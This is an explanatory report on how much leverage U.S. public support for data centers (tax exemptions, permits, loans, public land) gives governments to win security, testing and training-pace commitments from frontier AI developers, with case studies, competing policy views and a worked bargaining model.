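# How much leverage public support gives governments over frontier AI developers

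## What governments give and who builds the computing for frontier AI

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). All of them depend on very large data centers, which governments in the United States support. States waive sales tax on the computers, cities discount the property tax, and federal agencies can offer loans, land or faster permits. Governments can ask for something in return, and most already do, usually jobs and investment. Whether a government could instead ask for changes in how the companies train, test and guard their models depends on what it gives, to whom, and whether the recipient could do without it.

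### Why frontier models need large data centers

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts its training data well. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 calculations. No single chip could finish that in a useful time, so developers split the work among hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that each perform trillions of calculations a second. Packing the chips close together is cheap and efficient but makes them hot. According to Ostrovsky, less than half of an AI data center's power goes to the chips, and cooling uses much of the rest.

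The final training run also accounts for only a small part of a developer's computing. Developers use many times as much on experiments and abandoned models, and they need still more after release to answer users. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates who owns and uses AI chips, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and half to serve its products. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes.

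Single sites have grown just as fast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses a dataset of over 500 machines, found that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months. As of November 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for its computers. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's capacity figures are estimates, many of them inferred from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and it expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion buys computing hardware and $14 billion everything else, from land to generators.

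### The parties to one project

The company that trains a model often owns neither the building nor the chips. The campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, involves many firms. OpenAI uses the site under Stargate, a $500 billion building program that also involves the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Lancium, an energy company, developed the campus. Crusoe, which specializes in AI infrastructure, constructs the buildings. In October 2024, it announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with two investors, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, to pay for the first of them (Crusoe, 2024).

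By May 2025 the project had grown to eight buildings and $15 billion. JPMorgan Chase arranged the construction loans, and a single tenant took the whole campus on a long lease, according to *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025), a notice from Blue Owl's law firm. *Crusoe lands US$11.6B in financing for OpenAI's biggest data centre* (Hemmadi, 2025) identifies the reported tenant as Oracle, with OpenAI buying computing from it. Oracle also owns the hardware, according to *OpenAI Stargate* (Epoch AI, 2026). In *Project Radiance* (2025), the Development Corporation of Abilene, the city's development agency, puts the total for the same eight buildings at $47 billion, presumably because it counts the computers as well as the buildings.

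The Abilene site has a direct connection to the Texas grid, run by ERCOT, and gets the rest of its power from gas turbines on the site, according to a fact sheet from Oracle (2025). DTE Energy will provide all the power for OpenAI's planned site in Saline Township, Michigan. Abilene gave the project there an 85% discount on city property tax for two decades, and Taylor County signed its own abatement, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported. The city made its agreements with Crusoe and Lancium, not with OpenAI, whose models run at the site.

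Other sites involve fewer companies. Amazon owns the computing at New Carlisle and Anthropic uses it. Meta both owns and uses its Prometheus site. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta are the hyperscalers, very large cloud or internet companies that build data centers for themselves. Google and Meta are also frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have no large older business to pay for their computing, and developers like them are called labs. Both own very little hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a younger company that borrows heavily to buy AI chips and rents them out. Rivals also rent to each other. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 site in Memphis and Anthropic as its user.

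The parties also change over time. OpenAI had planned to enlarge the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but moved the extra capacity to other locations, and Microsoft joined Crusoe on the adjacent site.

### What governments can give

Public support here means anything of value that a government gives a project and could withhold. Seven forms come up repeatedly.

| Form of support | How it works | Who grants it |
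|---|---|---|
| State sales-tax exemption | The company pays no sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and, in some states, electricity. | The legislature, usually with a state agency certifying each project |
| Local property-tax abatement | A city or county forgives part of the yearly tax on a site for a set number of years. | City councils, counties, local development commissions |
| Federal expensing | The company deducts the full cost of equipment from taxable income in the first year instead of over several years, which postpones its tax. | Congress, through the tax code |
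| Loan or guarantee | The government lends the money itself, or promises to cover private lenders' losses if the borrower cannot pay. | A public lending agency |
| Grant or equity stake | The government pays part of the cost outright, or invests and takes shares in return. | A legislature or an agency with funds to spend |
| Public land | The government leases or sells a site that it owns. | The agency that holds the land |
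| Faster permits and power approvals | Officials shorten a review, or move a project forward in it, so that construction or grid connection starts sooner. | Environmental agencies, utility regulators, grid operators |

The sales-tax exemption is the most widespread state measure, and it covers chips, the most expensive part of the project. Indiana waives its 7% tax on equipment and electricity for 25 to 50 years in most awards, and Amazon received 50 years for New Carlisle (Smith and Bonilla Muñiz, 2026, *Indiana report details $825 million in data center tax breaks*). Local governments in Indiana decide separately on property tax. According to WBAA's *Indiana is offering millions in data center tax breaks*, a Marion County commission approved $240 million in property tax relief for one developer in September 2026, while DC Blox, another developer, dropped its request for $113 million after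 local pressure.

In *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a 2026 paper for the National Taxpayers Union, Walczak argues that the sales-tax exemption for servers is not a favor, because a sales tax should fall on final consumers. Nearly every state exempts factory machinery for that reason, and Walczak considers servers production equipment too. The argument is reasonable as tax policy, but it matters less for bargaining, because a state can withhold the exemption whatever it is called. California, for example, taxes data center equipment at the full rate. Walczak would prefer that every data center receive the exemption by right, and a state that adopted this rule could no longer use the exemption to bargain.

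### Support by right and support by decision

By Walczak's count, New York and West Virginia are the only two states where every data center gets the equipment exemption automatically. Federal expensing is similar, because a company that buys qualifying equipment claims the deduction on its tax return and no official judges the merits of the project.

Most states ask for more. According to National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*, Texas requires at least 100,000 square feet, $200 million of investment over five years and 20 jobs that pay above the local average, and its comptroller had certified 138 facilities by July 2026. Minimum investments elsewhere range from $2 million in parts of Maryland to $450 million in Kentucky, according to Hong's *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (2026). Some states add a clawback, a clause that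 lets the government recover the money if the company breaks its promises. Virginia includes one in the memorandum it signs with each recipient. Legislatures fixed the main terms of these conditions in advance, so an official who wanted a safety commitment from one particular company could not simply add it.

Ohio gives its officials more discretion. A state board, the Tax Credit Authority, may exempt a project fully, partly or not at all, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). The last projects it approved got half the exemption for ten years, and in May 2026 the governor had it stop considering new requests. In Nevada, a project that meets every requirement still pays 4.6% unless two-thirds of a state board vote to lower the rate, to as little as 2%. Mississippi gives its officials a moderate amount of discretion. Its statute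 sets out a standard package with thresholds for investment, jobs and pay, but a company also needs approval from the state's development authority, according to News From The States.

Permits and land-use approvals can give officials more power than the tax code does. Pennsylvania put a data center project in Hazle Township on its permit fast track, granted it more than a dozen state permits, and gave Amazon, the eventual user, a tax exemption certificate. The township then denied the builder, NorthPoint Development, a zoning approval, which halted the project. NorthPoint sued, lost in county court, appealed, and then offered the community a package worth $165 million, including a new police department and $10,000 for each eligible household, as WPSU's *What to know about Pennsylvania's data center tax exemption* reported. NorthPoint made this unusually large offer after losing an approval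 the project could not proceed without, even with the state's help.

A government can bargain with a single company only over support that an official may refuse. Legislatures can rewrite statutes, and in November 2026 Texas lawmakers filed at least five bills to repeal the state's exemption. One would let existing certificates run their term, and another, as its author describes it, would cancel them. But a repeal would affect careful and careless developers alike, so threatening repeal does not reward any company for behaving differently from its competitors.

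### Leverage and regulation

Leverage is the ability to get a company to do something burdensome that it would not otherwise do, by giving or withholding something it values. Regulation, by contrast, binds a company whether or not it takes public help. A developer can avoid the conditions on a tax exemption by paying the tax, but to avoid complying with a law it has to leave the jurisdiction or break the law.

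Robinson reported in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* that Washington State Governor Bob Ferguson wants to abolish the state's last sales-tax exemption for new data centers. The same package would make developers bear the cost of the power they use, meet stringent water standards and disclose their water and energy use. Those duties would be regulation, because they would apply even to a company that never asked the state for anything. By abolishing the exemption, the state would give up one source of leverage.

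Permits can involve both regulation and public support. Requiring a company to get a permit before it builds is regulation, but reviewing its application ahead of others gives it a benefit. In Texas, the governor has paused both grid connections and state environmental permits for data centers until an audit due in December 2026 is complete, which shows how much an executive can withhold without changing the tax code. However, withholding approvals from everyone is different from granting them in exchange for a promise, and an agency may lack the legal authority to ask for promises unrelated to the permit.

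### The conduct at issue

Governments may want to use public support to influence five kinds of conduct. The first is securing model weights against both outside thieves and the developer's own staff, since anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it. The second is testing models before release for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. The third is outside evaluation, in which people who do not answer to the developer do some of that testing. The fourth is incident reporting, which obliges a company to tell a public body when a model or its safeguards fail seriously. The fifth is the pace of training, meaning how soon a developer starts its next large run and whether it will slow down or pause if its safeguards are not ready. The first four require money, staff and some delay. Slowing down could make a developer fall behind its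 competitors, so it is likely to be by far the hardest to obtain in return for support.

Data center deals seldom address any of this. Virginia requires $150 million of investment and 50 jobs. Illinois adds a labor agreement and either carbon neutrality or a green-building certificate, and Michigan adds clean-energy purchases. None of the terms Walczak lists for these states concerns what the computers are used for. Abilene's development agency likewise presented its project in terms of 400 jobs and $22.6 million a year in city property tax.

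Auditors can count jobs and read water meters, yet when Texas auditors reviewed 20 certified facilities, six did not meet the law's requirements. A model developer's conduct is harder to observe from the site. Satellite images can show roughly how much power a campus could use, but Epoch AI cautions that one campus may run many workloads at once or serve several customers. Its size is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone there is training a new model, or how fast.

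## Four views on using public support to change developers' conduct

Governments already attach jobs and investment targets to their support for data centers, so they could also attach terms about how developers secure, test and train their models. Some writers want governments to do this. Others think that the support is too small to persuade developers to accept demanding terms, that conditions would push projects elsewhere, or that support is the wrong tool. Few of these writers were considering frontier developers' conduct. Several were writing about subsidies or tax policy, so their arguments apply to safety conditions only by extension.

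### Support as a bargaining chip

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, set out a detailed plan for such a bargain in early 2025. It proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions of the United States where the federal government would help companies quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. A cluster is a group of linked computers that can work on one task, such as a training run. Training clusters need not be near a model's users, so the zones could go wherever power is easiest to supply, such as on federal land or at retiring coal plants.

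The government would mainly speed up power supply and permitting. The Defense Production Act, which gives the president broad powers over industry for national defense, would supply much of the legal authority. Officials could require manufacturers to fill data centers' orders for gas turbines and transformers first. They could also lend to power projects that private lenders consider too uncertain, such as small nuclear reactors and new kinds of geothermal plants. Agencies would exempt low-impact steps, such as design work and buying materials, from lengthy environmental review. The institute suggests the act might let officials waive some reviews altogether, though it acknowledges this would break with current practice.

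In return, the builders, operators and users of these data centers would have to invest in security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers, including state-backed hackers. Because the terms cover users, they would apply to a lab that rents its computing. In a submission to the federal government that March, the Institute for Progress (2025) proposed starting from existing standards, such as the top level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors. It considers these standards insufficient, so federal agencies would also help screen staff and try to break into the data centers to find weaknesses. Companies might want this help anyway, since the institute believes they generally lack the expertise to stop such attackers alone.

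The institute argues for a common requirement because developers compete with each other. If one company spends heavily on preventing theft and its rivals do not, it bears the cost and delay alone, and its rivals may overtake it. Much of the benefit goes to the public, which would suffer if a hostile state stole a powerful model. Every developer therefore has a reason to spend too little on security, even if all of them would prefer everyone to be secure. If the government requires the same security from all of them, no company falls behind by complying.

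This argument works only if nearly everyone joins. A company that built outside the zones would take on none of the duties and would keep the advantage that the institute wants to remove. The zones would therefore have to attract every leading developer. The institute thinks they could, because it regards easier and faster access to energy as the most valuable thing Washington can offer. It estimated that a chip of the generation before Nvidia's 2025 flagship has a capital cost of about $11,250 a year over four years and uses about $550 of electricity a year, so a company that owns such chips but has no power to run them loses roughly twenty times what the electricity would have cost.

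Even if the bargain worked, it would cover only some of the conduct at issue. The institute asks developers for security, but not for pre-release tests for dangerous abilities or limits on the pace of training, and the zones exist to help companies build faster.

The conditions in the AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* have different aims. AI Now, a research organization critical of the largest technology companies, wants Congress first to repeal federal tax incentives for AI firms and data centers, then to attach binding terms to any remaining support, including federal expensing and faster permits. It insists that nobody should use the conditions to justify new funding.

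Under these terms, recipients would pay the full cost of the power plants and lines that serve them. They would use renewable energy at every hour of the day and give up state and local tax abatements. They could not buy back their own stock for a set period, and no executive could earn more than $5 million a year until comprehensive rules protected the public from data center harms. Operators would hire local staff directly, pay at least a living wage and stay neutral when workers tried to form a union. They would also report their water and energy use every month and their jobs every year.

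AI Now has given enforcement more thought than most. Under its proposals, a company that broke a condition would automatically have to repay part of its support, and officials would check the company's claims against independent records, such as payroll data from unemployment insurance. Companies would also have to name everyone involved in a project, including the end user and the ultimate parent company, so that they could not avoid limits by moving ownership to a subsidiary. None of AI Now's conditions concerns the safety of models, but a government that wanted safety conditions would need much the same enforcement measures.

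The two institutes' aims for public support conflict. The Institute for Progress considers gas turbines essential in the near term and raises the possibility of overriding state and local restrictions, while AI Now would bar gas and require full deference to state and local authorities. They would also judge a refusal differently. The Institute for Progress would have failed to secure the developer's models if the developer turned down a zone and built elsewhere, but AI Now would have what it wanted in the first place if a developer gave up its federal tax breaks to escape AI Now's terms.

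### Support as too small to buy anything costly

The sums that states give up look small next to what companies spend. Angelo (2026), in *Meta’s $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion*, puts spending on American data centers at nearly $700 billion in 2026. Virginia, Georgia and Texas, three of the largest markets, together give up about $5.5 billion a year. The two figures do not cover the same projects, but the gap is so wide that comparable figures would probably not close it.

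Kasia Tarczynska, an analyst at Good Jobs First, which tracks public subsidies, told Angelo that the industry "doesn't need any public investments or support". She was objecting to the subsidies, not assessing them as leverage. If she is right, though, a company loses little by refusing subsidies, and it will refuse them if a government demands much in return. A developer that believes a few months' delay could cost it the lead would be unlikely to accept that delay to save sales tax.

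Defense contracting works similarly, according to Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organization RAND. Contractors must follow detailed security rules to handle classified information, but firms that do not rely on government work can decline the rules and give up the contracts.

The recent growth of data centers also gives this view some support. When the Institute for Progress proposed its zones, it described a 5-gigawatt cluster as about 50 times larger than the biggest at the time, which implies that the biggest drew around 100 megawatts. Amazon's New Carlisle campus now has about ten times that capacity, and Amazon built it without a Special Compute Zone. The comparison is rough, because a campus can hold more than one cluster, and Amazon received generous tax relief from Indiana. Still, companies evidently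 did not need the federal bargain to build on a much larger scale.

The argument is weaker for a single project than for the industry as a whole. Louisiana will exempt the equipment at Meta's Hyperion site from sales tax for 20 years. Sherwood News, whose analysis Angelo cites, estimated that Meta would save about $3.3 billion on $35 billion of chips. Even Meta would notice saving nearly a tenth on the most expensive part of a project, and it might accept a modest condition to keep the exemption. Comparing dollars also misses support that money cannot easily replace, such as a faster permit, which a company may be unable to buy.

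### Conditions as a reason to build elsewhere

Even a company that would accept a condition might prefer to build where nobody imposes one. Walczak offers Virginia as a warning. The state had abundant fiber-optic cable, affordable power and a cluster of early internet companies, yet by the late 2000s it was losing data center projects to North Carolina and other states that taxed them less. Virginia then adopted its own sales-tax exemption and recovered so well that other states copied it. Walczak concludes that tax mattered more once the spread of fiber networks gave companies more places to choose from.

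To show why an operator might move, Walczak models a data center with $1 billion of investment and $33 million in annual profit. At the average combined sales tax rate, it would pay $58.3 million in its first year and then an average of $9.7 million a year as it replaced its servers. Those later payments would take 29% of its profit before sales tax. Many states exempt the same equipment, so Walczak thinks many operators could face a "binary" choice between investing in a state that taxes it and investing in one that does not.

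He also points to California, which taxes data center equipment in full. It has 11.7% of the existing data centers in the seven largest state markets but only 3.7% of the planned ones. Walczak acknowledges that tax is far from California's only cost, so the smaller share doesn't show how many projects the tax drove away.

All of this evidence concerns the cost of losing an exemption, not the cost of meeting a condition. Walczak himself says that large hyperscale projects can often meet the states' existing requirements easily. A safety condition would send a project elsewhere only if meeting it cost more than the site's advantages were worth. The modeled data center is also an ordinary facility with thin margins. A frontier developer may care far more about getting computing capacity six months sooner than about saving 6% or 7% on equipment.

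But a state has reasons to be cautious. According to Walczak, data centers provide almost 45% of county revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia. A county in that position would bear the whole loss if a project left, while people everywhere would share the benefit of a safer model. If one state acted alone, a developer might also move its next campus to another state without changing how it trained its models.

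A federal condition would stop companies from playing states against each other, but they might still go abroad. The Institute for Progress takes this risk seriously even though it favors conditions. It warned that Gulf governments were courting AI companies with cheap energy and large investment funds. It also criticized a January 2025 order from President Biden for requiring clean power at data centers on federal land, which it thought would put building in America at a disadvantage. But it listed reasons to stay, including American engineering talent and better protection against theft. It therefore holds that whether a condition would drive projects away depends on how burdensome it is and what the government gives in exchange.

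This worry is consistent with the claim that support is small. A tax break worth a few percent of a project might be too small to affect whether a company builds, but it could still affect which of two similar states the company picks. In that case, a state could lose projects by adding conditions and still have too little leverage to change a developer's conduct.

### Support as the wrong instrument

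There are two separate arguments against attaching safety conditions to government support for data centers. One is about what a sales tax is for, and the other is about who should have to follow safety rules.

Walczak argues that states should exempt servers from tax by right, like factory machinery, partly because a tax on equipment accumulates along a supply chain. For example, a cereal maker uses cloud computing to schedule production, and a grocery chain uses it to track stock. If a state taxes the servers behind both services, some of that tax enters the price of the cereal at each stage, and shoppers pay it even in states that exempt groceries.

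According to Walczak, states came to treat servers differently from other production machinery by historical accident. Their definitions of production machinery did not fit digital services, so lawmakers wrote new exemptions when data centers grew large. They structured these as incentives, partly because an agreement with a company let officials claim credit for its investment. Walczak thinks this choice later made an ordinary tax rule look like a favor. He notes that critics attack a data center exemption that costs a fraction of the $11.5 billion Texas forgoes each year by exempting property used in manufacturing, which hardly anyone objects to.

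Walczak does not discuss conditions on model safety, but his principle would rule them out along with the existing conditions on jobs. On his view, a state that threatened to tax a developer's servers unless the developer changed its testing would be using a penalty that no other manufacturer faces. He also warns that states that break long-term agreements could deter investors in other industries. But his argument applies only to sales tax on equipment, and it gives no reason to give developers loans, public land or priority in a permit queue without conditions.

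The argument about safety law starts from the danger a model poses. If a stolen or poorly tested model could harm the public, it could do so whether or not its developer took a tax break. A condition attached to public support would not bind companies that can do without that support, which may well include the richest developers.

Mitch and colleagues examined this choice for security. They studied how American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care get companies to follow security rules, and they interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They then compared four approaches for frontier AI.

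| Approach | Which developers it covers | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Those that choose to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Those that choose to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
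| Self-regulation with government help | Those that choose to cooperate | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments. The researchers found too little public data on security performance to say which kind of regime works best in practice. The incentive they considered is also the chance to sell AI to federal agencies, not help with data centers. A company can decline either one, and in both cases a government that demands too much in return will lose participants. But a developer may weigh the loss of a federal customer very differently from a higher tax bill.

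The history of the electric grid supports the case for mandates. For years, an industry body asked power companies to follow voluntary reliability standards, and some did not fully comply. In 2005, Congress gave the body power to penalize them. Mitch and colleagues sketch a similar regime for AI, with the strictest rules for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, about the size of a recent frontier training run. Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million, and a regulator could halt training until the company fixed serious security problems. Taking back a tax break would do much less, since the company would usually lose only what the government had given it.

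Mandates can fail too. The number of investigators enforcing federal health privacy rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. Legal authority for the chemical security program expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce it. Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict rules could slow American developers and help competitors in countries such as China. They think strict government standards may make sense if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter measures if the danger is smaller.

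Supporters of conditions can add that binding standards of this kind would need a new act of Congress, while the Institute for Progress designed most of its plan around powers that the executive branch already has. An incentive can also be nearly as strong as a mandate. A nuclear plant cannot operate without a license, so the threat of losing it works much like a legal order. An approval for power or construction might give a government similar leverage if the developer had no other way to get its computing.

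### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Some of this dispute is about principle, such as whether a sales tax should ever fall on servers. Much of it depends on facts:

- **How much is support worth to a company?** Those who call it too small compare tax relief with total spending. The Institute for Progress expects faster power to be worth far more than its price.
- **Does support decide where companies build?** If they would have chosen the same site anyway, a state could add conditions or end its tax breaks without losing the project. Walczak's account of Virginia suggests otherwise.
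- **Which companies need help?** Tarczynska speaks of the industry as a whole, but a hyperscaler with large profits and a neocloud with large debts may be in very different positions.
- **Would a condition reach the company that trains the model?** The recipient may be a builder or a landlord, as in Abilene, with the developer one or two contracts away.
- **Can the federal government really deliver land, permits and power sooner than companies can get them on their own?** The bargain behind Special Compute Zones depends on it.
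- **Could a developer that disliked the terms move its training abroad?** The answer depends on the power, chips and security available there, and on whether the American government would allow the move.
- **Does the public body that grants the support have the authority and expertise to judge AI safety?** A county can withhold a tax abatement without knowing how to evaluate a model.
- **Do companies keep their promises once they have the money?** AI Now would have governments take support back automatically, and the Institute for Progress would have federal teams test the data centers' defenses. Either approach works only if officials act on what they find.

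## When a company would accept a condition rather than refuse the support

When a government offers a company conditional support, the company can accept, build without the support, or take the project to another government. Its choice depends on what the support is worth to it, what the condition would cost, and what it could get elsewhere.

### The basic comparison

Let S be the value of the support to the company and C the cost of meeting the condition. Let A be the value of the best support on offer elsewhere, minus the cost of moving the project there, including any delay or disadvantage of the new site. All three are in dollars and measured relative to building at the original site without support.

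If the company accepts, it gains S − C. If it refuses, it can build at the original site unaided and gain nothing, or move and gain A. It therefore accepts when

S − C ≥ max(A, 0)

where max(A, 0) means whichever of A and zero is larger. If moving would cost more than the rival support is worth, A is negative and the company ignores it.

The rule also gives the most a condition can cost the company before it refuses the support. This limit is S if the company would otherwise build at the same site unaided, and S − A if a rival government makes it an offer worth A. Generous support therefore gives a government little leverage when another government is just as generous.

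### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans a $10 billion campus with $7 billion of taxable equipment, in a state with a 6% sales tax. Exempting that equipment would save the developer S = $420 million. These figures and the costs below are illustrative, although the equipment share is close to Epoch AI's estimate for real sites. The example assumes that the company receiving the exemption trains the models itself.

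Suppose first that the state asks for outside evaluation of the developer's models, which costs $30 million a year. Operators typically replace servers every three to five years, according to OPB's *Data center tax break close to getting zapped by Washington Legislature* (2026). Over five years the evaluations would cost $150 million, and the developer would accept because it would still be $270 million better off. A 20-year exemption that also covered replacement servers could be worth four times as much, but 20 years of evaluations would also cost four times as much.

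Now suppose the state asks the developer to delay its next model by six months. If the model would earn $500 million a month in profit, the delay costs $3 billion, about seven times the exemption. The developer refuses, pays the tax and releases the model on time. The $420 million exemption would cover a delay of only about 25 days. The developer would accept six months only if each month cost it $70 million or less.

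A company that needs the exemption is not necessarily easier to influence. If the campus would lose $300 million without support and gain only $120 million with the exemption, the developer would cancel the project rather than accept a condition that cost more than $120 million. Even the evaluations would be too expensive.

### When other governments offer the same support

If a neighboring state offers the same exemption, the developer can escape the condition by moving. S − A then equals the cost of moving, capped at S, so the first state can ask for at most that much.

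| Situation | Most expensive condition the developer would accept | Evaluation ($150 million) | Six-month delay ($3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other government offers support | $420 million | Accepts | Refuses and pays the tax |
| A neighbor offers the same exemption; moving costs $40 million | $40 million | Moves | Moves |
| A neighbor offers the same exemption; moving costs $200 million | $200 million | Accepts | Moves |
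| Every state attaches the same condition to the same exemption | $420 million | Accepts | Refuses and pays the tax |

Robinson reported that around 38 to 40 states offer sales-tax exemptions for data centers, so companies often have a choice of states. A state with an unusually good site could still attach a condition, because the developer would lose a lot by going elsewhere.

*Bidding for Firms* (Slattery, 2025) models this competition as an open auction, in which states keep raising their offers for a firm until only one is left. Adding a condition works like lowering a bid, so a state that offers $420 million and asks for $150 million of evaluations is in effect bidding $270 million. Slattery estimates that states compete away their gains from winning, leaving firms with all of the surplus. The data cover 2002 to 2017, before the boom in AI data centers, according to Microeconomic Insights'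 *Bidding for Firms*. They also concern subsidies that officials negotiated with individual firms, whereas most data center exemptions follow a statute. But if states compete as hard for data centers, they have little room to ask for more. A state could raise its offer to cover the cost of the evaluations, but it would then be paying for them in full.

If every state imposed the same condition, C would reduce the value of the neighbor's offer as much as the first state's, so moving would no longer help and the limit would return to $420 million. A federal condition would have the same effect unless the developer went abroad. But the exemption on this campus would be worth no more than before, so the six-month delay would still be too expensive.

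States would find it hard to agree on such a condition. Good Jobs First, discussing an earlier version of Slattery's paper, noted that New York did better in a simulation where no state could offer subsidies, while Alabama did better when states competed. Companies were 28% better off under competition, so they would have reason to lobby against any limit. A common condition is milder than a ban, but a state that gains from competition would still be tempted to drop the condition to attract its neighbors' projects.

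### Whether the threat is believable

The model so far assumes that a company loses the support if it refuses the condition. A company that expects the government to give in has less reason to accept. If it sees only a one-in-four chance that the state will withhold the exemption, refusing costs it an expected $105 million instead of $420 million, so it would refuse rather than spend $150 million on the evaluations.

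A government loses least by withholding support when the company would build anyway, because it keeps both the project and the tax. If the company would leave, the government loses the project. Companies therefore have reason to say they would leave, and officials may not know whether they mean it. When Washington State lawmakers considered a tax exemption for two data centers in Spokane County, the chair of the House Finance Committee said the project would not happen without it. A former county commissioner said the data centers would probably come regardless, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Washington lawmakers consider tax break for two data centers in Spokane County*. If the former commissioner was right, the state could have asked for conditions costing up to the full value of the exemption.

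A threat to withdraw support can be difficult to carry out. Ohio's legislature voted to end the state's tax exemption for data centers, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the measure. In March 2026, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Meta joined business groups and construction unions in urging the House speaker not to override the veto (WVXU, *Big tech, unions ask Ohio leader to leave data center tax break*, 2026). By June the speaker thought an override was probably impossible because the unions' opposition had reduced the number of votes for it. He seemed willing to settle for a bill that would halve new exemptions and set rules on matters such as water use, but that bill also stalled before the summer recess.

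One state senator estimated that even full repeal would have left 76% of the market unaffected because of contracts that Meta, Google and Amazon had signed years earlier, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers fail to reach agreement on data center regulations*. The threat still had some force, because DeWine's pause on new requests gave companies without a contract reason to worry.

In Virginia, the Senate proposed ending the exemption in 2027, eight years early. The dispute held up the state budget until June 2026, days before a possible government shutdown. The final deal kept the exemption but taxed data centers' electricity. The exemption costs the state about $1.9 billion a year and the new tax raises up to $600 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). The tax could therefore recover almost a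 third of the exemption's cost. Senator Louise Lucas, who had led the push for repeal, said she would have preferred another method but would not let the government shut down, according to WVTF's *Legislators, advocates on Virginia’s new data center tax and regulation scheme* (2026).

### How bargaining power shifts after construction

Virginia's electricity tax also falls on data centers that companies have already built. Raymond Vernon described a similar pattern, the "obsolescing bargain", in *Sovereignty at bay* (1971), a study of American multinational companies. Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries, so governments offer it good terms. Once the company has dug a mine, which it cannot move, the government can raise taxes, demand more or even seize the property.

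In the model, construction raises the cost of moving and so reduces A. A state's leverage can also exceed the value of its support, because the state can impose taxes that a company cannot avoid by giving up an exemption. Virginia's tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of construction costs, a $10 billion campus would have about 0.23 gigawatts of server power. If it ran constantly at that level, it would owe roughly $22 million a year, not counting power for cooling or any refund under the $600 million cap.

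Washington State changed the terms for existing sites more directly in 2026, when it ended the tax exemption for replacement servers but kept it for new facilities. Operators must now pay 6.5% tax when they replace servers. Opponents argued that companies had relied on certificates from the state and that the change would breach a contract, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6231* (2026). The Washington Office of Financial Management's *Notice of House Passage for Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6231* projected $63.1 million in revenue in fiscal year 2027, rising to $90.3 million in 2035. One senator feared losing business to Oregon, but Oregon had paused its data center tax breaks for a year that March, as The Spokesman-Review's *WA data centers lose tax exemptions starting July 1* reported, which made moving there less attractive.

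*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviewed later research and found that this shift in power was much weaker outside mining and oil. Manufacturers, especially high-technology ones, often kept their bargaining power because their investments were easier to move and host governments wanted more of their technology. In Mexico's car industry, the government was strongest when foreign companies first wanted to enter, and the companies gained power as they built ties with local firms. Allies also helped in mining. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, Kennecott, which had cultivated allies in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got none.

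A data center's building and grid connection are fixed in place like a mine, but its servers are more like factory equipment, because the operator replaces them every few years and can put the new ones elsewhere. The owner may also be planning other campuses that the state would like to host. Unions have sided with the companies too, opposing repeal in Ohio and the new tax in Washington. GeekWire (2026) reported that the industry defeated a bill on data centers' electricity rates and environmental impacts in the same session that ended Washington's exemption for replacement servers.

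If a state changes the terms later, companies may also value its promises less. After Virginia's budget deal, the head of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, accused lawmakers of "breaking its commitments" and said companies would favor more stable states, according to WSLS's *Virginia lawmakers pass budget despite data center controversies* (2026). He had an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. If the developer in the example expected to lose half of its exemption, the offer would be worth only $210 million to it, and it would agree to less in return.

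Clawbacks let a government use the stronger position it has after construction without changing the terms. The company agrees to the repayment clause before it builds, and the government enforces it once leaving has become expensive. The Spokane County bill, for example, would have required a company to create at least 35 well-paid jobs, or three for every 20,000 square feet of server space, and to pay the exempted tax if it fell short.

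A clawback for the evaluations would work the same way. If the developer thought there was a 50% chance that officials would notice a breach and demand all $420 million back, it would expect to lose $210 million by skipping evaluations that cost $150 million, so it would keep its promise. At 25%, it would expect to lose only $105 million, so it would save money by breaking the promise. No clawback limited to the original support could enforce the six-month delay, because the developer could repay the $420 million, release its model on time and avoid a $3 billion loss.

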